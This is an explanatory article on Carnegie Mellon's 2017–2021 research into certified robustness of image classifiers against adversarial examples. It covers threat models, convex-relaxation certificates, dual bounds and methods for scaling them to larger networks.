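# Carnegie Mellon's research on certified and provable adversarial robustness, 2017–2021

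## Adversarial examples and the case for proof

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to cause an error. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. Most of this research is empirical, meaning that researchers attack a model with the best methods they know and count the failures. Researchers in the smaller field of certified robustness try to prove mathematically that, for a given image, no alteration within stated limits changes the model's answer. Such a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

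Between 2017 and 2021, Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed widely used methods of both kinds. It did some of this work with the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, a research unit of the German engineering company.

### Classifiers and their data

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which transform that list layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer skips this step and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. The network predicts the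 class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly against the others.

Three collections of labelled images recur throughout this research.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, three colours | 3,072 | 10 |
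| ImageNet | Colour photographs of many kinds of object and animal | Varies; usually cropped to 224 × 224, three colours | 150,528 | 1,000 |

An ImageNet picture holds nearly 200 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, so success on MNIST is weak evidence of success on ImageNet. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that each MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits after quite large changes. Researchers therefore test MNIST models against much larger changes than they use on photographs.

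### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness*, their tutorial at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Mądry and Kolter used a photograph of a pig, which a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When a particular pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the same network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

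The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images.

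Goodfellow and colleagues explained much of this with arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and each input shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect increases with the number of inputs even though each one moves by only ε. On an ImageNet picture, shifts of 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, raise the sum by about 590m.

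A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether raising or lowering it makes the loss larger, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

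Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger variant. It takes many small steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient for each one and then bringing the image back within the permitted limits.

### Threat models

A claim of robustness is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Without limits on the changes, an attacker could fool any classifier by replacing the photograph of the pig with one of an airliner. Most serious defences assume a "white-box" attacker, who has the network's full design and all its weights. The perturbation set contains all the altered images that the threat model permits.

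The usual perturbation set is a norm ball, which limits only the size of the change. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image in which no single number differs from the original by more than ε. Digital images store each number as a level from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker shift every number in the image by up to 8 levels. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), so the attacker can make small changes to many numbers or larger changes to a few. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

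Results for one ball do not convert neatly into results for the other. On a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 excludes those corners but includes some changes that the ℓ∞ ball excludes, such as changing one number from 0 to 1.

### Attacks bound the damage from below, certificates from above

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula, borrowed from the older field of robust optimization. Write θ for the network's weights, x for an image with label y, S for the set of permitted changes and L for the loss. The goal is then to

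minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change δ that does the most harm, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights for which even that change does little harm. The attacker moves second and can therefore tailor the attack to the finished network.

Nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum efficiently for a large network, since the loss is an irregular function of the image. An attack such as PGD gives a *lower* bound on the worst-case loss, because it finds one harmful change and the loss at that change is at most the true maximum. A certificate rests on an *upper* bound, which the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere in the set. The same holds for error rates. Suppose PGD makes a model fail on 30% of test images, and another 60% are correctly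 classified and certified. The true worst-case error then lies between 30% and 40%. Better attacks can narrow this range from below, and better proof techniques can narrow it from above.

Researchers judge by experiment how close attacks come to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might exist.

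Each bound can also be used to train a network. *Adversarial training* runs an attack on every training image and trains the network on the attacked versions. Certified training minimizes the provable upper bound. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the online tutorial by Kolter and Mądry, reports that adversarial training produced models with better accuracy on unaltered images and better results against the strongest attacks then available than certified training did. This was a reason to keep both methods, and Kolter's group went on to work on both.

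### Sound and complete verification

To certify an image, one takes the margin between the logit of the correct class and that of some wrong class, and asks how small it can become anywhere in the perturbation set. If the minimum is positive for every wrong class, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, state the problem in this form. (Because a low margin means a high loss, a proof here needs a lower bound on the margin, which comes to the same thing as an upper bound on the loss.)

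A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within the set. It is complete if such an example exists whenever it fails to certify an image. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that completeness rules out false alarms. An incomplete verifier calculates a conservative bound on the margin instead of the exact minimum. When it fails to certify an image, the image may be vulnerable, or the bound may be too loose. Practical methods give up completeness but keep soundness, because soundness makes a certificate a proof. Some relax soundness slightly, accepting a small, preset probability of a wrong certificate, such as 0.1%.

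ReLUs make completeness computationally hard. Once the sign of every unit's input is known, the network reduces to a linear function and the minimum is easy to find, but n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Their exact solver put off deciding a unit's state until the search required it, and many units never needed a decision. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units.

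That was a large advance, but still far short of the size needed for image classification. Even the small MNIST network in Kolter and Mądry's tutorial has about 47,000 ReLU units. By 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had reached networks of roughly 100,000 activations, but only when training had restricted what the networks could represent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that most complete verifiers now use branch and bound. They split the problem into cases and drop each case as soon as a quickly computed bound settles it. Approximate verifiers also face a theoretical limit. Li and colleagues report that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact one would.

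### The broken defences of 2017 and 2018

Researchers in 2017 thus had proofs only for tiny networks. For useful networks, the evidence that a defence worked was that the attacks tried against it had failed. Defences tested this way had a poor record. A technique called distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, seemed to stop adversarial examples until Carlini and Wagner defeated it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Another group argued that changes of angle and distance would make adversarial examples harmless to self-driving cars, but within months others had built examples that worked despite such changes.

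The most systematic attack on unproven defences was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, February 2018). It examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven appeared robust only because their gradients were unusable. Some passed the image through a step with no derivative, so PGD had no direction to follow and failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Against these, the researchers ran the network forwards as usual but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9% for the defences used on their own, and broke the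 seventh in part.

One of the two defences without this flaw was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, who had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack; Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. So an empirical defence could be reported accurately and hold up against later attacks. But nobody could tell it from the others beforehand, because all nine had passed their authors' tests. A single successful attack breaks a defence, so establishing that it is secure requires showing that no attack can succeed.

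Evaluations of defences had not improved much years later. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a defence, from a top security conference, whose accuracy rose under the authors' own attack. When he changed one character of code to reverse the attack's direction, accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

### The Carnegie Mellon programme

Eric Wong, then a doctoral student of Kolter's, had begun work on proofs before the ICLR results came out. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) called the cycle of defence and attack "untenable". A single successful attack on a high-stakes system may be extremely damaging, so attackers win if each defence holds only until the next attack. Wong and Kolter wanted a guarantee that would hold even if the attacker knew everything about the network.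 They obtained one by enclosing all the outputs that a perturbed image could produce in a larger convex region, over which the worst case is easy to bound.

The argument for proof is persuasive only for perturbations within the set that the proof covers. For example, a proof about an ℓ∞ ball gives no guarantee against an attacker who uses perturbations outside that ball.

Three other doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon did much of the work that followed: Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld on randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an image, and Leslie Rice on adversarial training. The main papers, by date of first release, are these:

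- November 2017: Wong and Kolter, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples*
- May 2018: Wong, Frank Schmidt, Jan Hendrik Metzen and Kolter, *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses*
- February 2019: Cohen and colleagues, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*
- February 2019: Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*
- September 2019: Pratyush Maini, Wong and Kolter, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*
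- January 2020: Wong, Rice and Kolter, *Fast Is Better Than Free*
- February 2020: Rice, Wong and Kolter, *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*
- March 2020: Hadi Salman and colleagues, with Kolter, *Denoised Smoothing*
- July 2020: Wong and Kolter, *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*

Much of this list follows from two tasks that Wong and Kolter set at the end of the 2017 paper. The more pressing task was to scale up their method. The computation needed for their bounds grew with the number of values in the image, and they judged it "completely infeasible" for datasets like ImageNet. The other task was to describe attacks that no norm ball captures. They cited specially made glasses that had fooled face-recognition software, and simple rotations and shifts that had fooled image classifiers. A small rotation changes many pixels by a large amount, but a person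 hardly notices it.

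## Proving robustness with a convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter's method encloses a network's reachable outputs in a convex region. This region contains every output that an attacker can reach but may also include some that no attacker can, so the method is sound but incomplete.

### The set of reachable outputs

Consider a network with one hidden layer. Write x for the original image, x′ for the attacked one, a for the inputs to the hidden units, h for their outputs and z for the logits. To turn the correct class into one particular wrong class, the attacker tries to minimize the margin, z(correct) − z(wrong), subject to four conditions:

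- every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x
- a = W₁x′ + b₁
- h = max(0, a)
- z = W₂h + b₂

Wong and Kolter use the term "adversarial polytope" for the set of all logits z that satisfy these conditions. Certifying an MNIST image takes nine proofs, one for each wrong class, that the smallest margin in this set is positive.

The margin and three of the four conditions are linear. The exception is the ReLU condition, because the graph of max(0, a) bends at zero. If that condition were linear too, the problem would be a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

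### A triangle in place of each ReLU

Suppose a unit's input a provably stays between bounds ℓ and u for every image in the ball. If ℓ is at least zero, the unit's output h always equals a. If u is at most zero, h is always zero. Both cases are linear, so the relaxation represents them exactly.

The difficult case is ℓ < 0 < u. The graph of the ReLU then runs flat from (ℓ, 0) to (0, 0) and climbs from there to (u, u). Wong and Kolter replaced this bent line with the triangle that has those three points as corners:

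h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. It is loosest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −uℓ/(u − ℓ). For bounds of −1 and 1, this excess is 0.5. For bounds of −0.1 and 1, it is only about 0.09, so a unit whose bounds barely cross zero loosens the relaxation only slightly.

Using a triangle for every such unit turns the problem into a linear program. Its minimum is at most the true worst-case margin, because the relaxed problem lets the attacker use every combination of activations the real network can produce, plus some it cannot.

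Kolter's group, Locus Lab (2019), tried this in a blog post on a toy problem with twelve points in a plane, two classes, and a network of 100 hidden units that standard training had fitted perfectly. The linear program certified eight of the twelve points. Three others were not robust, because the square of permitted changes around each one crossed the boundary between the classes. The last point was visibly safe, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. On ordinary networks trained on real data, the group found the relaxation "far too loose to be useful".

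### Where the looseness comes from

A network with a single input and two hidden units is enough to show the loss. Let both units compute ReLU(x), with x anywhere between −ε and ε, and let the margin be

0.4 + (first unit) − (second unit)

The two units always have the same output, so the true margin is 0.4 whatever the attacker does.

In the relaxed problem, each unit has its own triangle. At x = 0, both triangles allow outputs from 0 to ε/2. The imaginary attacker sets the first unit to 0 and the second to ε/2, and the margin falls to 0.4 − ε/2. No other x lowers the margin further, since the triangles narrow to a point at both ends.

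A cruder method, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Here each output lies between 0 and ε, so the worst case has the first unit at 0 and the second at ε, which gives a bound of 0.4 − ε.

| ε | True margin | Relaxation | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

At ε = 0.6, the convex relaxation proves the network robust, but interval bounds do not. At ε = 1, neither method proves it, although the network is still robust.

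The interval bound combines a first unit that is off, which requires x ≤ 0, with a second unit at its maximum, which requires x = ε. The relaxation excludes this combination because both triangles share one value of x. But once x is fixed, the relaxation lets each output vary independently within its triangle, so it still does not capture how the units move together. In a real network, many units respond to overlapping groups of pixels, and the same kind of error arises wherever their effects should cancel.

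One remedy is to enclose several units jointly, which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) calls multi-neuron relaxation. In the example, a joint enclosure of the two units would include the constraint that their outputs are equal, and the bound would be exactly 0.4. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint relaxations are also not complete in general, although cutting the input region into convex pieces can restore completeness. Here a single cut at x = 0 is enough, because both units are linear on either side of it and no triangles remain.

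Tighter bounds do not necessarily improve training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that well-tuned training with plain intervals performs about as well as the more elaborate methods derived from it.

### Why any dual solution is a proof

Solving linear programs for every image and every wrong class is slow, and training would require solving them again after each change to the weights. Wong and Kolter avoided solving them by using their duals.

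Every linear program has a dual, which one can construct by adding up constraints. Multiply each constraint by some number, choosing the signs so that the inequalities still point the right way, and add the results. With suitable multipliers, everything that varies cancels except the margin, and what remains is a statement of the form

margin ≥ J

where J is a number that depends on the multipliers. This statement holds at every point that satisfies the constraints, simply because it is a sum of things that hold there. Multipliers that meet these requirements are called a feasible dual solution. The dual program asks for the feasible solution with the largest J, but the inequality does not depend on finding it. For any feasible choice,

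true worst margin ≥ minimum of the relaxed problem ≥ J

A poor choice of multipliers makes J lower than necessary, so the method may fail to certify an image that is robust. But whichever multipliers are chosen, a positive J proves that no allowed perturbation can move the image into that wrong class.

### The dual as a backward pass

In this particular dual, nearly all of the multipliers follow from one another, and one can calculate them by going backwards through the network:

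1. Start with a vector c that has +1 for the correct class, −1 for the wrong class and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the transpose of W₂ gives w, the weight of each hidden unit's output in the margin.
2. Replace each hidden unit by a straight line. A unit that is always on has slope 1, and one that is always off has slope 0. For a unit that crosses zero, the choice depends on the sign of its weight. If the weight is negative, a high output hurts the margin, so the proof needs the upper edge of the triangle, with slope u/(u − ℓ). If the weight is positive, a low output hurts, and the proof needs a line that stays below the ReLU. Any line h = αa with α between 0 and 1 will do. Multiplying each weight by its slope gives v.
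3. Multiply v by the transpose of W₁ to get g, the weight of each pixel.

For one hidden layer the bound is then

J = g·x + v·b₁ + c·b₂ − ε·Σ|gᵢ| − Σ|vⱼ|·|ℓⱼ|

where the last sum covers only the crossing units with negative weight. (Wong and Kolter write the same quantities with the opposite sign and call them ν.) The first three terms give the margin that this straightened-out network would have on the original image. The fourth subtracts the most that an attacker can gain by moving every pixel by ε in its harmful direction, as in the fast gradient sign method. The fifth is the price of the triangles. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of g takes the place of the sum of absolute values.

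The computation that Wong and Kolter call the dual network resembles backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. Both multiply by transposed weight matrices and by a slope for each ReLU, but in backpropagation those slopes are always 0 or 1. Because the dual network consists of ordinary network operations, standard deep-learning software can run and differentiate it.

Only the values of α remain free. One could search for the best value at each unit, but Wong and Kolter set each one to u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the triangle's upper edge. The line below the ReLU is then parallel to the line above it, and the slope no longer depends on the sign of the weight. The backward pass becomes a linear function of c, so a computer can process many vectors c at once with the same matrices.

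The two-unit example shows what is at stake. There ℓ = −ε and u = ε, so the upper edge has slope 1/2. The first unit has weight +1 and slope α, the second has weight −1 and slope 1/2, and the input's weight is therefore g = α − 1/2. The formula gives

J = 0.4 − ε·|α − 1/2| − ε/2

Setting α to 1/2, as in Wong and Kolter's rule, gives a bound of 0.4 − ε/2, the exact minimum of the linear program. Setting it to 0 or 1 gives 0.4 − ε, which is no better than interval bounds. At ε = 0.6, any α strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 proves the network safe. Other values still give valid bounds, but they are too weak to prove safety. In larger networks the fixed rule is generally not the best choice, so J falls somewhat below the minimum of the linear program, which is in turn below the true worst margin.

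### Bounds for every layer

The relaxation requires the bounds ℓ and u for each unit. They are easy to find for the first hidden layer. Each pixel's value can change by at most ε, so a unit's input can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

Wong and Kolter used the same method to compute bounds for later layers. Finding the lowest value that a unit's input can take is the same kind of problem as before, except that the network ends at that layer and the input replaces the margin. The dual network gives a lower bound on the input, and a second pass with the sign reversed gives an upper bound. The method works through the layers in order because the bounds for the third layer depend on the triangles in the second. Errors accumulate along the way, because loose early bounds produce large triangles, which loosen the bounds in later layers.

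### Training on the bound

The looseness depends on the weights, which training can change. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the differences between each wrong class's logit and the correct class's, and it rises as any of these differences increases. Wong and Kolter calculated J for each wrong class, which guarantees that the difference is at most −J everywhere in the ball. They then computed the loss with −J in place of each wrong class's logit and 0 in place of the correct class's. The result is an upper bound on the loss under the worst possible attack, and training lowers this bound.

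Training on the bound can make a network more robust and its robustness easier to prove. In the toy problem with twelve points, Locus Lab trained a network of the same design this way and certified all twelve.

Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), HAR (smartphone motion-sensor measurements, which the network sorts by the wearer's activity) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). All the certificates are for ℓ∞ balls.

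| Dataset | ε | Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | Standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | On the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
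| SVHN | 0.01 | Standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | On the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, Wong and Kolter give a certified error of 40.67% in their table of results but 42.09% in their text. The table above has the first figure.)

On MNIST, a PGD attack could make the standard network misclassify more than four in five test images. For the network trained on the bound, no attack of the same size could raise the error above 5.82%, and accuracy on unaltered digits was less than one percentage point below the standard network's.

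Results were weaker on the other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the error on unaltered images more than doubled. On SVHN, the only dataset of colour photographs, the radius was a tenth of that used on MNIST, or about 2.5 of 255 intensity levels. Even at this smaller radius, the network had no certified correct answer for two in five images.

### How close the bound comes to the truth

The gap between the PGD and certified figures could arise because PGD misses adversarial examples or because the certificates are too loose. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, resolved this question for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network. Their complete verifier keeps the linear conditions but adds a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose input can cross zero, then searches over the combinations. They also used Wong and Kolter's code to train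 networks of the same design for larger radii. For every test image, they found either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

| ε | Clean error | PGD error | Exact worst-case error | Certified error from the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

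At ε = 0.1, PGD had missed adversarial examples for 0.27% of the images, while the relaxation had failed to certify 1.44% that were in fact safe. Most of the gap was thus slack in the proof. Both errors grow with the radius. At 0.4, the relaxation left more than 13% of the test images without a certificate that they deserved, and PGD missed almost 10% that were vulnerable. (Tjeng and colleagues measured a clean error of 1.89% on the first network, slightly above the 1.80% that Wong and Kolter reported.)

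An exact answer was possible only because of how the network had been trained. It has 4,804 ReLUs, but for a typical image only about 121 were undecided, meaning they could be on for some permitted changes and off for others. The search took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When Tjeng and colleagues trained a network of the same design on PGD attacks instead, about 546 units were undecided and the average time rose to 136 seconds. This may be because each undecided unit can loosen the bound, so training on the bound tends to produce weights that keep units firmly on or off. The effect hardly extends past the training radius. For the network trained at 0.1, the number of undecided units rose sharply as soon as the radius exceeded 0.102.

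Fast bounds did much worse on networks not trained for verification. On small standard MNIST networks, the largest ℓ∞ radius that any incomplete method could certify was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### The Stanford certificate

At almost the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) at Stanford University independently developed another trainable certificate. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, they bounded how steeply the margin can change anywhere in the ball by letting the slope of each ReLU take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The resulting maximization is still intractable, so they relaxed it to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution for each pair of classes serves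 the whole dataset. On MNIST, at the same radius of 0.1, they certified that no attack could raise their network's error above 35%. Its error on unaltered digits was 4.2%.

Wong and Kolter's 5.82% is about a sixth of the Stanford group's 35%, but the two figures come from very different networks. The Stanford method could handle only one hidden layer, which had 500 units in the network they used. Wong and Kolter's network had several layers, including convolutional ones, which slide small filters across the image. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the Stanford design with their own method and sent it to the Stanford group. Its certified error was 26%. The better bound therefore explains only part of the improvement, and most of it comes from handling deeper networks.

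The Stanford network withstood PGD better, with 15% error against 22%, even though its certificate was weaker. Raghunathan and colleagues also applied each bound to the other group's network. The semidefinite bound gave a certified error of 93% on Wong and Kolter's network, and the linear bound gave 99% on the Stanford one. Both bounds were too loose to be useful, although both networks were fairly robust. A high certified error may therefore mean only that the network was trained for a different bound. Later that year, the Stanford group reduced this dependence on training in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), which presented a tighter relaxation that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to it.

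### What the proof guarantees for a new image

Each certificate covers a single image, and the certified error of 5.82% is the share of MNIST test images that lack a certificate for the correct class. This figure is a statistical estimate of the certified error on other digits, and it assumes that those digits resemble the test set.

A deployed network receives images without labels, and an attacker may have altered them. Wong and Kolter showed that the same calculation can serve as a detector. The detector tries to certify the class that the network assigns to the received image x′ over the ball of radius ε around x′, and flags the image if certification fails. If an attacker made x′ by changing each pixel of an original image x by at most ε, then x lies inside that ball, so a successful certificate implies that the network would have given x the same class. The detector therefore has no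 false negatives for such attacks, because any that change the prediction make certification fail.

The detector can raise a false alarm when an unaltered image lies close to the boundary between two classes or when the bound is too loose. The published error rates imply that it would flag between 4.0% and 5.8% of unaltered MNIST test images and at least 20% of those in SVHN. A certificate for x′ also does not show that the predicted class is correct. If the network already misclassified the original image, the detector can accept the wrong answer.

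*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that detecting adversarial examples is closely related to classifying them correctly. Given a detector that works at distance ε, one can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2. For each image it receives, the classifier searches the surrounding ball of radius ε/2 for any image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's class. If the detector accepts the clean original, the search must succeed, and whatever it finds lies within ε of the original, where the detector's guarantee holds. The search may take impractically long, so the result does not rule out efficient detectors, but it gives reason to doubt claims of much better detection than the best known robust classification. Wong and Kolter make no such claim for their detector, since the clean images it accepts are exactly those whose predictions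 it can already certify at the full radius.

Kolter returned to provable detection in 2021 with two other co-authors. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) develops the idea by reserving several output classes for suspected attacks.

### The cost

Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU. That is manageable for a single network, but MNIST is the smallest of the standard image datasets, and this network was small even for MNIST.

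Memory also limited the method, because the calculation has to track each unit that crosses zero separately. There are more of these units when the radius is larger or the network has not yet been trained on the bound. According to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), an attempt to compute these certificates for another convolutional MNIST network ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, it became feasible only after 32 passes through the training data with Wong and Kolter's loss. The computation required for the layer-by-layer bounds grew quadratically with the number of hidden units, a problem Wong and Kolter solved the following year.

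## Scaling the relaxation to larger networks

Wong and Kolter's method required computation that grew quadratically with network size, and it handled only plain ReLU networks. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues removed both limits in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018). They also proposed combining several networks into a cascade, which produced their best-known results, but other researchers later proved that the cascade's certificates are invalid. Three of the paper's four authors, Frank Schmidt, Jan Hendrik Metzen and Kolter, were affiliated with the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence.

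### Dual layers

Many image classifiers are not a simple chain of layers. A residual network, or ResNet, has skip connections, which add one layer's output back in a few layers later. Wong and Kolter had derived their bound for a chain that alternates matrix multiplications with ReLUs, so every new design would have needed a new derivation. Wong and colleagues found a way to derive the bound one operation at a time.

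The backward pass described earlier turns weights on a layer's outputs into weights on its inputs. Suppose an operation f receives z and outputs f(z), and the proof has so far put weights w on those outputs. It now needs weights v on the inputs and a constant h such that

w·f(z) ≥ v·z − h

for every z that can occur. The smallest h that works is

h = max over z of [ v·z − w·f(z) ]

This quantity is the Fenchel conjugate of the function w·f at the slope v. It measures how far one must lower a straight line of that slope so that it never rises above the function. A "dual layer" consists of a rule for choosing v and an upper bound on h. Chaining these inequalities from the last layer back to the image, where the pixels have weights g, gives

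margin ≥ g·x − ε·‖g‖ − (the sum of all the h's)

For an ℓ∞ ball, ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute values of g. Each h depends on one operation only, which is why the pieces fit together in any order:

- **Matrix multiplication, Wz + b.** Here v is the transpose of W times w, and h is −w·b. The inequality is an exact equality, so this step loses nothing.
- **ReLU.** A unit that crosses zero gets the same slope u/(u − ℓ) as before, and h is the price of the triangle.
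- **Skip connection.** The weights that arrive along the two paths add up. The connection reappears in the backward pass, running the other way.
- **Batch normalization.** This common step rescales and shifts each unit's input. At test time the scale and shift are fixed, so it is linear and exact. But it centres the inputs near zero, where the triangles are loosest, and Wong and colleagues found that it weakened the bounds in practice.

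They also derived a dual layer for the hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. A program can automatically combine such dual layers into a bound for a whole network, much as deep-learning software assembles gradients.

### Why the exact bound is expensive

To bound a unit's input, the method needs the sum Σ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the weight of pixel i in that input. Without the absolute values, this sum would take little computation. The backward pass is linear once the slopes are fixed, so sending any chosen numbers rᵢ through the network as a single vector gives Σrᵢgᵢ for every unit in a layer at once.

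Absolute values rule out this shortcut because each gᵢ has to be computed separately before its sign is removed. That takes one pass for every pixel value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. Computing the penalty for the triangles takes another pass for every unit that crosses zero. A larger network needs more passes, and each pass takes more computation, so the total grows quadratically with network size.

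### Estimating the sum with Cauchy noise

Wong and colleagues replaced these passes with a small, fixed number of random ones. They drew the numbers rᵢ from the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produces extreme values far more often. A weighted sum of independent draws from this distribution also follows a Cauchy distribution, and its scale is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The method relies on this property, called 1-stability, which Li, Hastie and Church (2007) explain in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l_1*.

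The proof is short. The characteristic function of a standard Cauchy number, meaning the average of exp(itr), is exp(−|t|). For gᵢrᵢ it is exp(−|gᵢ|·|t|). Characteristic functions of independent numbers multiply, so for Σgᵢrᵢ it is

exp(−|t|·Σ|gᵢ|)

which belongs to a Cauchy distribution with scale d = Σ|gᵢ|. With normal random numbers, the squares of the weights would add up instead. For weights of 3 and −4, Cauchy noise gives a scale of 7, the ℓ1 norm, while normal noise gives a standard deviation of 5, the ℓ2 norm.

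It remains to estimate d from a handful of random results. Averaging their absolute values does not work, because the Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that the average is infinite. The median works, because a Cauchy number of scale d falls between −d and d with probability

(2/π)·arctan(1) = 1/2

Half of the absolute values are therefore below d and half are above it. Each random vector gives one such value for every unit, and the median of a unit's values across the vectors estimates Σ|gᵢ|.

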